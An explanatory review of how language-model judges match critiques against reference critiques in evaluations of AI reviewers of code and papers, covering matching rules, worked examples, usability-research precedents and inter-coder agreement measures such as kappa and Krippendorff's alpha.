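# How reliably language models judge whether two critiques raise the same issue

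## What is critique matching, and which oversight results depend on it?

Critique matching means deciding whether two critiques of the same piece of work raise the same issue. A critique is a statement that one specific thing in the work is wrong, missing or in need of change, such as a bug in a program or a missing control in an experiment. Large language models now write critiques of code, scientific papers and other models' answers. To evaluate these critiques, researchers usually compare them with reference critiques, which describe issues that human reviewers found or that the researchers planted. There are often too many comparisons to make by hand, so researchers use a second language model, called the matching judge, to make them.

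Deciding whether two critiques raise the same issue can be hard even for a careful person. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of machine-learning papers with the official human reviews. In one case, the human reviewer wrote that the paper's core metric "lacks formal validation of its estimator", and the AI reviewer wrote that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure". Both critiques question whether the estimator measures the right thing. But the human reviewer asked for a missing check, while the AI reviewer asserted, in effect, that the estimator would fail it. Adding a validation might satisfy the human reviewer, but it would not resolve the AI reviewer's objection.

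Jin credited the AI reviewer with finding the official reviewer's issue, but separately penalised it for treating a moderate problem as a fatal one. A stricter scorer could have recorded a missed issue and an unrelated extra complaint. Researchers disagree about when two critiques count as raising the same issue.

### Why exact comparison does not work

Critics matter for AI oversight because people increasingly have to check work that they cannot easily check alone. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to model-written code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that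 checks every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) inside OpenAI. They built it because coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly check. Anyone who relies on such a reviewer will want to know what share of the real defects it finds.

Generated code can be checked by running tests, but critiques can't. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, call matching the central challenge in evaluating code review, because a reviewer's findings are free text with only approximate line numbers. An older approach scores a comment by the words it shares with a reference comment. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, explain that this can give a high score to a comment that uses the reference's vocabulary but points to the wrong line, and a low score to one that identifies a serious security hole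 in different words. They also note that most benchmarks have a single reference per code change, although two experienced reviewers may leave quite different comments that are equally valid. A judge that compares meaning can handle differences in wording, but it can't make up for valid issues missing from the reference list.

### The matching pipeline

Most studies split each review into single critiques, form pairs, ask the judge whether the two critiques in each pair raise the same issue, and turn the verdicts into a metric. Errors can enter at every step.

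Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 2,960 critiques of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the human reviews into separate critiques by hand, using bullet points, words such as "First" and paragraph breaks. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had about 510,000 reviews to split and used a language model. A model can skip a critique, invent one, cut one in two or leave several demands bundled together. Skipping and inventing seem to be rare. When Gusev ran the model on reviews that people had already divided into 1,930 critiques, it picked up at least part of 96.7% of them, and only 0.7% of the claims it extracted fell outside them. This check is less informative about whether the model divides critiques in the right places, since a critique cut in two would still count as found.

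Jin audited 684 proposed matches and found 56 errors. In 33 of these, the matching system recorded a full match where only a partial one existed. In a typical case, the official reviewer asks for more benchmarks, while the AI reviewer asks for benchmarks, statistical tests and error analysis. These errors don't change Jin's recall figure, which also counts partial matches, but they would inflate any metric that counts only full matches.

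The simplest way to pair critiques is to compare every critique in one review with every critique in the other, but this can produce many pairs. Kim and colleagues had 65,704. Some researchers therefore settle the easy cases by rule. Kumar and colleagues use two rules that decide about 70% of cases without a model. They accept a match if the two findings cite the same file, lie within five lines of each other and have compatible types. They count a critic's finding as a false alarm if it is in a file that has no reference defect. The first rule can match two different bugs on neighbouring lines, and the second can deny credit to a reviewer who describes the right bug but places it in the file that calls the faulty function. Gusev avoids pairs by giving a model all the critiques of one paper and asking it to sort them into groups. The model receives only the extracted claims, so it cannot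 recover context lost in the splitting step.

**Judging.** The judge can treat two different issues as the same (a false match) or fail to recognise one issue in two wordings (a missed match). Its instructions shift the balance between these errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) instructs its judge to leave a pair out when in doubt. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws planted in research designs, forbids its judge to give full credit merely because a critique mentions the same metric or dataset as the planted flaw. Such rules should reduce false matches but probably increase missed ones.

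Gusev compared the grouping model's links with the majority vote of three other models. Of the links the grouping model made, 83.6% matched the majority vote (precision), and the grouping model found 78.4% of the links the majority made (recall). Gusev acknowledges that a comparison among models cannot rule out errors they all share.

Even if every verdict on whether two critiques match is correct, the score depends on how matches are counted. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) allows each AI comment to match only one human comment, to prevent double credit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* allows many-to-many matches, because an AI reviewer may combine two points that human reviewers raised separately. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) counts a known bug as detected if at least one of the critic's comments matches it. Under that rule, a single false match makes a missed bug count as detected,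 and a critic that posts more comments has more chances of getting a false match.

Counting distinct issues is also difficult because pairwise matches can chain together. Suppose one reviewer writes that a paper has no ablation study, another that it uses only one dataset, and a third that its evaluation is weak. A lenient judge may match the third critique to each of the others, which puts all three in one group even though the first two have little in common. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) handles this by having a model reread any group of more than two claims and split it if the claims do not all raise the same issue.

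Matching errors can also occur in the reference list. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,269 multi-round code reviews and used a model to merge comments from different rounds about the same defect. A wrong merge removes a defect from the list before any critic has looked at the code. To guard against this, they ran the annotation three times, dropped every task on which the runs disagreed, and had developers check the rest.

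### Results that rest on matching

Four common kinds of result depend directly on the judge's verdicts.

| Result | How to compute it | Effect of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Critique recall | Reference critiques that the critic's output matches, divided by all reference critiques | Too high |
| Precision against a reference list | The critic's critiques that match a reference, divided by all the critic's critiques | Too high |
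| Overlap between reviewers | Issues that two reviewers share, divided by some count of their issues | Too high |
| Number of distinct issues | Issues that remain after merging all matches | Too low |

The main result reported is usually recall. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, the system Reviewer2 recovered 64.4% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31.1% for human reviews. Reviewer2 kept its lead under all three of the benchmark's judges, which is some evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the exact percentages, since all three judges could be too lenient in the same way.

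Precision against a reference list counts every unmatched critique as a mistake, although such critiques are often valid. In Jin's study, 42% to 83% of the AI critiques of accepted papers matched nothing in the official reviews. An audit of 200 unmatched critiques suggested that many were legitimate points the official reviewers had not raised. To allow for such comments, *SWE-PRBench* has a separate label, "plausible", for those that are factually right but absent from the human review.

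Overlap needs particular care because studies compute it in different ways. Gusev divides the number of shared problems by the size of the smaller set. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of distinct problems in reviews A and B, then

$$o(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|,|G_B|)}$$

If two reviews raise eight issues each and share two of them, Gusev's formula gives an overlap of 2/8, or 25%. Kim and colleagues instead report the share of all critique pairs that match, which for the same reviews would be 2 out of 64, or about 3%. Their results show the same gap. Only 3.4% of pairs from two different human reviewers match, yet a second human reviewer raises 25.8% of the first one's critiques. Their figure of 20.9% for pairs from two different AI models is comparable to the 3.4%, but not to an overlap from Gusev.

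The number of distinct issues measures how much a further reviewer adds. Gusev found that three reviews of one paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, together contained an average of 19.9 distinct critiques in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027. The average number of critiques per review rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3, so three reviews contained about 22 critiques in both years. The grouping model removed fewer than two of them as repeats in 2026 and about three in 2027, so the whole decline comes from roughly one extra merge per paper. Gusev repeated the analysis on a smaller sample with three other models, each splitting the reviews into critiques and grouping those that matched. Overlap rose between the two years with every model, but its average level in that sample ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model.

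### Same, correct or better

Kim and colleagues give an example of two reviewers who both object to Figure 2 of a paper. One says the error bars are missing, and the other says the colour scheme is inaccessible. These are different issues. Both critiques may be correct, and most scientists would probably think the error bars matter more. Whether two critiques raise the same issue, whether a critique is correct, and which of two critiques is better are separate questions, and a judge can be good at answering one and poor at answering another.

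In Kim and colleagues' data, scientists rated the correctness of each critique separately from the matching. They judged 84.4% of the AI critiques with a human counterpart to be correct, and 81.8% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. A match with a human reviewer was therefore almost no evidence that the AI critique was right. Reference critiques can also be wrong, since even the best-rated human reviewer of each paper was correct only 92.3% of the time on average. Repeating a human mistake still raises an AI critic's recall.

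Trębacz and colleagues met the same limit when they measured how many known bugs their reviewer found with more or less time to think. They warned that the test could not show whether any new findings were correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out a related problem: where a written specification leaves a value open, recall against a fixed list depends on the benchmark's definition of a defect as much as on the auditor.

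Most research on model judges concerns the third question, which of two answers is better or what score an answer deserves. Some well-known results about critics also concern quality and need no matching. For example, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code to human ones in 63% of cases. Evidence that a model judges quality well does not by itself show that it can match critiques, because it could rank critiques just as experts do and still treat every complaint about Figure 2 as the same. In code review, even the evidence on quality is limited. Khan and colleagues found that most benchmarks with a model judge do not report how well its scores agree with those of experts.

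### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Measuring how well a judge matches critiques requires pairs with known answers, usually from careful human labelling. The invented counts below are for a judge that has read 1,000 such pairs.

| | Judge: match | Judge: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly match** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Truly different** | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| **Total** | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

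Sensitivity is the share of truly matching pairs that the judge calls a match, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly different pairs that it calls different, 912 out of 950, or 96%. Prevalence is the share of all pairs that truly match, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The judge is right about 957 of the 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 95.7%, but a judge that always answered "different" would reach 95%. Because most pairs are different, even a small error rate on them produces many false matches. Of the 83 matches the judge reports, 38 are wrong, which gives an apparent match rate of 8.3% when the true rate is 5%. If half of the pairs truly matched, the same judge would report 470 matches, of which only 20 would be wrong.

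This shift in prevalence occurs in real studies. Kim and colleagues tested their judge on 164 labelled pairs, 43% of which matched, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. They estimate that only 3.4% of pairs from two different human reviewers match. If the judge's error rates are the same on those pairs, it reports about three true matches and three false ones per 100 pairs, so roughly half of its reported matches are wrong. They correct their published percentages for this by assuming that the error rates carry over, but their labelled set could not test that assumption because it contained no pairs of two human critiques.

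## When do two critiques raise the same issue?

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can be measured only if each pair of critiques has a correct answer. That answer depends on what counts as raising the same issue. Researchers have written several rules for this, which lead to the same answer on easy pairs but different answers on harder ones.

### The rules in use

Kim and colleagues divide a critique into its target (the part of the paper it concerns), the criticism it makes of that target, and the evidence for the criticism. This gives four categories of pairs, in which the two critiques share all three parts, share the target and the criticism but cite different evidence, share only the target, or have different targets. They count a pair as a match when the target and the criticism are the same, even if the evidence differs. Under this rule, the complaints about missing error bars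 and poor colours in Figure 2 do not match, because they share a target but make different criticisms.

Jin instead classifies pairs of critiques by what the authors would have to fix. A pair is an exact match if "fixing one fixes the other", a partial match if the critiques "share an issue family but differ in scope", and related if they are "topically nearby but distinct". Only exact and partial matches count towards recall.

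Gusev also uses repair as the test, both when a model splits a review into critiques and when it groups critiques from different reviews. A single critique is a problem that the authors would answer with one fix or one reply, and two critiques belong together only if one fix or one reply would answer both. To group critiques, the model first sorts them by the element of the paper they concern, such as a theorem or the set of baselines (the existing methods with which a paper compares its own), and then groups them within each element. Two critiques that name different missing baselines stay apart because each calls for its own experiment. Gusev's instruction for doubtful cases is to "keep them apart".

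In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues have their judge look for pairs of critiques that express "the SAME underlying point", even at different levels of detail. Two critiques do not match just because they share a theme, such as experiments. The judge also receives the full paper under review, which can help when one reviewer refers to "the assumption in Section 3" and another describes the assumption without saying where it is.

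Benchmarks of code review describe their rules more briefly. According to the public documentation of its *code review benchmark*, the company Martian asks its judge "do these describe the same underlying issue?" and accepts different wording. The question does not define "issue". LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, also requires the critic to identify the same underlying problem "in the same code path". Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, is stricter still and requires the comment to cite the correct file and line.

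Suppose a function returns nothing when a file is missing, and another function crashes because it expects a value. The reference critique places the bug in the first function, while a critic explains the bug correctly but attaches the comment to the line that crashes. The critic would get credit under Martian's question and probably under LangChain's rule, since both functions are on the same path through the program. The comment would be a miss under Qodo's rule.

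### Four pairs under five rules

A fixed set of pairs makes the differences easier to see. Each row below contains a reference critique and an AI reviewer's critique of the same invented paper, which is about a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital.

| Pair | Reference critique | AI reviewer's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The paper does not compare the model with logistic regression. | Logistic regression often does well on hospital records, yet the paper leaves it out. |
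| Significance | The paper reports no significance tests. | The evaluation needs significance tests, data from a second hospital and an error analysis. |
| False alarms | The paper does not report how often the model raises false alarms. | The model raises too many false alarms to be useful on a ward. |
| Test data | The test data are too few. | Some patients in the test data also appear in the training data. |

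The verdicts in the next table come from applying the published rules by hand. The studies' own judges might decide some of these pairs differently.

| Rule | Baseline | Significance | False alarms | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Match | Match, after splitting | Different | Different |
| Jin | Exact | Partial (counts) | Probably partial (counts) | Related (does not count) |
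| Gusev | Match | Match, after splitting | Different | Different |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Match | Match | Unclear | Different |
| Martian | Match | Unclear | Unclear | Different |

All five rules give the same answer on the baseline pair, where only the evidence differs, and on the test-data pair, where the two critiques describe unrelated faults in the same data.

Whether the significance pair matches depends on whether the splitter divides the AI reviewer's critique. If it divides the critique into three, one part matches the reference exactly. If it leaves the critique whole, the pair does not match under Gusev's rule, because adding significance tests would not supply data from a second hospital. Fichtl and colleagues avoid this dependence by letting a critique that combines several points match each of them.

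The rules differ in substance on the false-alarm pair, where one critique is that a number is missing and the other is that the number is bad. Gusev's instructions include a very similar pair, in which one reviewer notes that a paper does not report its running cost and another complains that the method is costly to run. Gusev treats these as different issues because "one asks for a measurement, the other judges the design". Jin's example of the unvalidated estimator has the same structure, but Jin counted it as a match.

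If the reference list contained only these four critiques, the AI reviewer's recall would be 75% under Jin's rule and 50% under Gusev's. Recall under Gusev's rule would fall to 25% if the splitter did not split the bundled critique. A rule that required only that both critiques address the same part of the paper would give 100%.

The false-alarm pair also shows a weakness in any rule that treats two critiques as the same issue when one repair would settle both. If the authors measured the rate and found it was low, one new table would answer both reviewers. If the rate was high, the table would satisfy the reviewer who asked for the number but confirm the other reviewer's objection. Whether one reply would settle both critiques therefore depends on a measurement that nobody has made yet, and a judge that reads only the two critiques cannot determine the result.

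A critique may also have more than one acceptable fix. In a review that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer says a figure could include a comparison with a standard simulation method, but "at a minimum" the text should mention the method. If another reviewer insisted on the full comparison, running it would satisfy both reviewers, but mentioning the method would satisfy only the first.

### Granularity, scope and grouping

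All of these rules apply to single critiques, but reviewers do not divide their reviews into uniform units. The human reviews that Kim and colleagues split by hand contained from 1 to 72 critiques, with an average of 8.8. When Gusev ran a model on reviews from the same collection, the model found more than one critique in 30.0% of the passages that Kim and colleagues had treated as a single critique, and listed about three more critiques per review.

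Neither way of dividing the text is obviously wrong. Gusev treats a cause and its consequence as one critique, for example when a reviewer writes that an assumption is too strong and that a mathematical bound is therefore loose. Fichtl and colleagues tell their model to lean towards more items, so it might list the assumption and the bound separately. If an AI reviewer then objects only to the loose bound, its recall is 100% if the two count as one issue and 50% if they count separately.

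The two critiques in a pair can also differ in granularity. Jin calls it scope inflation when one critique in a match combines the other's complaint with further, independent demands, as in the significance pair.

Bundling makes the relation between two critiques asymmetric. Write $F(a)$ for the set of revisions that would resolve critique $a$. Two critiques raise strictly the same issue if the same revisions resolve both, so that $F(a)=F(b)$. If $b$ contains everything $a$ demands plus something more, every revision that resolves $b$ also resolves $a$, but some revisions resolve $a$ and leave part of $b$ open:

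$$F(b)\subset F(a)$$

Jin's phrase "if fixing one fixes the other" does not specify whether this must be true in both directions. If one direction were enough, every bundle would be an exact match. Jin has a separate category for differences in scope, so presumably fixing either critique must fix the other.

For recall, it matters which critique is broader. When the reference is narrow and the critic's statement is broad but explicit, as in the significance pair, an author who reads the critic's output learns about the defect. When the reference lists several faults in detail and the critic mentions only one, the author learns only part of what the reference contains. Jin's rule counts both cases as partial matches and gives them the same credit.

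A very general statement can match several specific ones. Fichtl and colleagues first planned to match praise as well as criticism, but in one case their judge matched a single broad compliment from an AI reviewer to six strengths listed by human reviewers. They dropped praise from their main measure. They found the effect much weaker for criticisms, which usually name a specific fault.

Asymmetry causes further trouble when researchers turn pairwise verdicts into a list of distinct issues. Such a list requires sameness to be transitive, meaning that if $a$ is the same as $b$ and $b$ is the same as $c$, then $a$ is the same as $c$. Having exactly the same fix is transitive, but partial matching is not. For example, a complaint about a weak evaluation can partially match both a complaint about a missing ablation study and one about using a single dataset, so all three get grouped as one issue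 even though the last two are separate.

The same pairwise verdicts on those three complaints can give one, two or three issues, depending on how a researcher groups them. A researcher who merges everything connected by a chain of matches counts one issue. One who requires every pair within a group to match counts two, and has to choose which specific complaint the broad one joins. One who sets aside critiques that link otherwise separate groups counts three.

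Gusev avoids chains by having the model place each critique in exactly one group. The drawback is that a broad critique can no longer match several specific ones. Gusev also allows each group to contain at most one critique from any review. If one reviewer says only that the evaluation is weak and another names both the missing ablation study and the single dataset, their reviews can share at most one issue. Under the many-to-many rule of Fichtl and colleagues, the broad complaint could match both specific ones, unless the judge rejected it as too vague. The first reviewer's recall of the second review would then be 100%, compared with at most 50% under Gusev's grouping.

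### Evidence from usability testing

Researchers in human-computer interaction had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same problem long before language models wrote critiques. In a typical usability test, people attempt tasks with software while an evaluator notes where they get stuck. Other methods predict such problems by inspecting the software without users. To validate a prediction method, researchers match the predicted problems against those that users had. Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson, in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (1997), argued that the matching procedures of the time lacked rigour or generality. They proposed a structured format for problem reports so that the descriptions being matched would be comparable.

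Matching also matters for measuring the evaluator effect, the finding that evaluators who study the same software report different problems. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators each analyse the same four videotaped sessions for *The evaluator effect in usability studies*. The evaluators reported 93 distinct problems in total. Only 20% of these were reported by all four, and 46% by only one. A later review by Hertzum and Jacobsen, *The evaluator effect*, found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across studies.

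Each of these percentages depends on a decision about which descriptions refer to the same problem. To study that decision, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, first individually and later in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was of similar size whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching. But the three groups disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar, so two matchers can report nearly the same overlap while basing it on different pairs.

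Fichtl and colleagues found a similar pattern with automated matchers. They compared their language-model judge with a cheaper method that converts each critique into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. The two methods gave almost the same share of human criticisms covered by the reviews, 0.37 with the language model and 0.36 with the other. Yet their agreement on which critiques matched was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 means they picked exactly the same pairs. The similar shares therefore do not show that either method found the right pairs.

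In another experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, tested whether the matching technique matters. They gave 52 novice evaluators the same problem descriptions from three studies and had them use one of four techniques:

- judging whether the problems have similar solutions
- grouping the problems in a way that helps the software's owner set priorities
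- applying a model that Lavery and colleagues had proposed
- classifying the problems with the User Action Framework, a tree of categories for the ways in which an interaction can go wrong.

The techniques led to different numbers of grouped and unique problems, and to different problems in the groups. This is directly relevant to critique matching because two of the techniques resemble rules used for critiques. Judging by similar solutions is close to the repair rules of Jin and Gusev, and the User Action Framework, like the rule of Kim and colleagues, has matchers break each description into parts. The matchers were students, so trained coders might differ less. But carelessness does not fully explain the differences, because the evaluators also reported paying attention to different things depending on the technique.

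The User Action Framework also provides a rough measure of how granularity affects agreement. MeasuringU's review *frameworks for classifying ui problems* describes a test in which ten usability experts used the framework to classify 15 problems. At the top level of the tree, their agreement had a kappa of 0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.719 at the fifth level but fell to 0.299 at the sixth and most detailed. The sample is small, and classifying problems is a different task from matching them. Still, the result suggests that people can agree on the general kind of problem but disagree on finer categories, which matters because a strict matching rule needs agreement at a fine level of detail.

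Having people work in pairs can shift the threshold for judging two problems to be the same. In a study of ten novices, Law and Hvannberg's *problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008) found that those who worked together to merge their lists ended up with fewer problems and rated them as more severe. Law and Hvannberg attributed this to persuasion, saying that the novices gave way during negotiation and grouped problems leniently.

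Hvannberg and Law repeated the study with eight novices and 71 problems in *Novice Evaluators’ Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively* (2017). The odds of merging a problem rather than keeping it separate were about 14 times higher when participants worked in pairs than when they worked alone. Part of this difference probably arose because participants working alone removed duplicates from their own lists, whereas pairs combined lists from two people who had studied the same recordings, and those lists would contain more duplicates. Confidence also rose for 56% of the problems that pairs merged, compared with 25% of those that individuals merged. The study had no independent answer key, so it cannot show whether the pairs' decisions were more accurate. These results are a reason to record each person's labels before any discussion when building an answer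 key for critique matching.

### A fact or a choice?

After their experiment with individuals, teams and experts, Hornbæk and Frøkjær proposed that researchers treat matching as a way to make sense of a set of problems, and stop assuming that a correct matching exists. Hornbæk went further in *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods*, which lists the assumption "that usability problems are real" among seven dogmas of the field. Reeves (2019) reached a related view in *how ux practitioners produce findings*, after observing usability tests at a design consultancy. Reeves describes findings as something observers work out together during a test, and questions the idea that they are simply "there to be found". If that is right, whether two people found the same problem depends partly on how we describe what they saw.

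The opposing view is most plausible for code. If a program crashes whenever a list is empty, the crash does not depend on how a reviewer describes it, so a judge that treats two comments about it as separate issues has made a mistake. The same holds for a flaw that researchers planted in a paper, since they know what they changed. Part of Martian's benchmark follows this logic. It compares an AI reviewer's comments with the fixes developers made afterwards, so the reference is a change to the program rather than another person's description.

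Even from the fixes, we cannot always tell how many defects there are. A developer may remove three bugs by rewriting one function, or need two separate changes to remove a single bug. Issues in critiques of papers are even harder to count, because many critiques ask for something the authors have not done, and what is missing can reasonably be divided in several ways. Fichtl and colleagues refined their instructions until the outputs they inspected agreed with their own judgment, which is a sensible way to develop a judge but makes their judgment the standard for what counts as the same issue.

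Some answers are wrong whichever rule is used. All five rules agreed on the baseline and test-data pairs, so a judge that misjudged either would be wrong under any of them. The hard pairs have right and wrong answers only once a researcher has chosen a rule. Under Gusev's rule, for example, a judge that merges complaints about two different missing baselines has made an error.

The same two critiques can reasonably count as a match when a metric measures recall but not when it counts distinct issues. Suppose a company wants to know whether its developers would have learned about a known bug. A critique that mentions the bug alongside two other demands should count, since the developers would have read about it. But if the company wants to know how many different problems a panel of reviewers found, counting that critique as a single issue would hide two of its demands.

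Gusev's results show how much the choice of rule can affect the measured overlap. Under the strict rule, reviews of the same ICLR paper had an overlap of 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. When Gusev counted any two critiques of the same part of the paper as shared, the overlap was 33.6% in 2026 and 44.0% in 2027. The rise was similar in percentage points, 9.3 under the strict rule and 10.4 under the lenient one. In relative terms, however, overlap grew by more than three quarters under the strict rule and by less than a third under the lenient one.

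## What standard of reliability should a matching judge meet?

Content analysis is the part of social science that turns text into counts. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. Such ratings are of little use if another team with the same written instructions would have rated the articles differently. Content analysts have therefore developed rules for testing their coders, and many of these rules come from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. Like a coder, a matching judge follows written instructions to assign labels that researchers then count.

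The rules are stricter than common practice. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) cites Krippendorff's finding that only about 69% of content analyses discuss reliability. The share is lower in research on machine-generated text, where a survey cited in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found an analysis of agreement in 18% of 135 papers.

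### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Each has a counterpart for model judges.

| Kind | Test for human coders | Test for a matching judge | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | One coder codes the same material again | One model judges the same pairs again | Those the model repeats every time |
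| Reproducibility | Different coders work independently from the same instructions | Different models, or models and people, judge the same pairs | Those all the judges share |
| Accuracy | Compare the codes with a trusted standard | Compare the verdicts with expert labels | Those in the expert labels |

Krippendorff considers stability the weakest evidence of reliability and accuracy the strongest. Stability is the easiest to test with a model, since it only requires rerunning the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge, three times each, whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. The alpha between a model's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. When the task was to pick the better of two conversations, even the most stable model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

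Researchers can make a judge almost perfectly stable by turning off random sampling, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. This did not make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, the best model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% across runs with it. A majority vote over three runs reached 80.6%.

A judge can be stable and still disagree with other judges. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how well-behaved other models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 10. When they ran it again, it gave identical scores 94% of the time. But when GPT-4.1-mini rated 100 of the same answers, the alpha between the two models was only 0.63. Rating behaviour is a different task from matching critiques, but two stable matching judges could also disagree if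 they drew the line between "same issue" and "related issue" in different places.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses can likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong. They recommend more than two coders, which makes it less likely that all misread the instructions in the same way. For critique matching, it would make sense to include a model from another developer and several people who know the field.

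Accuracy can only be measured against a standard, and Krippendorff notes that one rarely exists. Researchers who already had trusted labels for all their material would not need to code it. They can have trusted labels for a small subsample, however, and they usually test a matching judge on one. Kim and colleagues, for example, used 164 labelled pairs.

Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, argues that without a standard, the only defensible account of the data is what independent observers agree on. Expert labels can be such a standard for planted bugs, but when two reviewers complain about the same paper, an expert's label is only one more interpretation. So researchers should show that the experts agree with each other before describing a judge as accurate.

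### Four measures of agreement

The invented table below shows how two coders labelled the same 100 pairs of critiques. Coder A could be a person and coder B a model.

| | B: match | B: different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: match** | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| **A: different** | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

*Percent agreement*, written $A_o$, is the share of pairs to which both coders gave the same label. Here it is (6 + 86)/100, or 92%. Coders who assigned labels at random would still agree on some pairs, and the other three measures are meant to correct for that.

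*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement $A_e$ that would result if each coder handed out labels at random but at their usual rates:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

Coder A calls 8% of pairs a match and coder B calls 12%, so the agreement expected by chance is $A_e = 0.08\times0.12+0.92\times0.88 = 0.819$. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is $(0.92-0.819)/(1-0.819)$, or 0.56.

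*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance, so that $\alpha = 1-D_o/D_e$. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form for two coders and two labels:

$$\alpha=1-(n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\,n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels from both coders (200), $n_1$ is the number of "match" labels (20), $n_0$ is the number of "different" labels (180), and $o_{01}$ is the number of pairs on which the coders disagree (8). Alpha is $1-199\times8/(180\times20)$, which is also 0.56. Alpha can also handle missing labels, numerical scales and any number of coders.

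*AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two coders and two labels, Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, give it as

$$A_e=2q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the average share of "match" labels, here 10%. Chance agreement is therefore only 0.18, and AC1 is $(0.92-0.18)/(1-0.18)$, or 0.90.

Kappa and alpha are usually close, but they differ when one coder is much more lenient than the other. If coder B had called 30 pairs a match, including all eight of coder A's, kappa would be 0.34 and alpha 0.29. Kappa is higher because its chance term is calculated from each coder's own match rate, so part of coder B's leniency doesn't lower the score. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason. Artstein and Poesio also prefer alpha, or the closely related Scott's pi, for testing whether other coders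 could reproduce the labels, although they say the difference is small in practice. Alpha is the better choice here because leniency is one of the main faults to look for in a matching judge.

### When one label is rare

The gap between 0.56 and 0.90 arises because few of the pairs match. In the next table, agreement stays at 92% while the mix of labels changes. In the second row, the coders still disagree on eight pairs, but they agree that 46 match and 46 differ. In the third, a program that always answers "different" replaces coder B.

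| Comparison with coder A | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B, matches rare | 92% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Coder B, matches as common as differences | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Program that always answers "different" | 92% | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.91 |

When one label is very common, coders can agree on nearly every item and still get a low kappa or alpha. Researchers often call this a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because coders can agree on most items without telling the categories apart. The test is therefore whether they agree on the rare label. Artstein and Poesio show that if two coders use the rare label equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one coder's rare labels that the other coder confirms.

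Kim and colleagues' labels for whether each critique was correct show the same pattern in real data. Their scientists agreed on 85.8% of these labels, which corresponds to an AC1 of 0.82 but a kappa of only 0.28. These figures are consistent with about 89% of the labels being "correct". If the two scientists in each comparison marked critiques incorrect at the same rate, both marked about 4% of critiques incorrect, and when one marked a critique incorrect, the other would have agreed only about 36% of the time.

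Such labels can still give a fair estimate of the share of critiques that are correct, but they are a poor guide to which ones are wrong. In critique matching, the rare label is usually "match", and recall and overlap are calculated from the matches. A low alpha means that the matches are doubtful, but most of the judge's labels may still be right, since nearly all the "different" labels may be correct.

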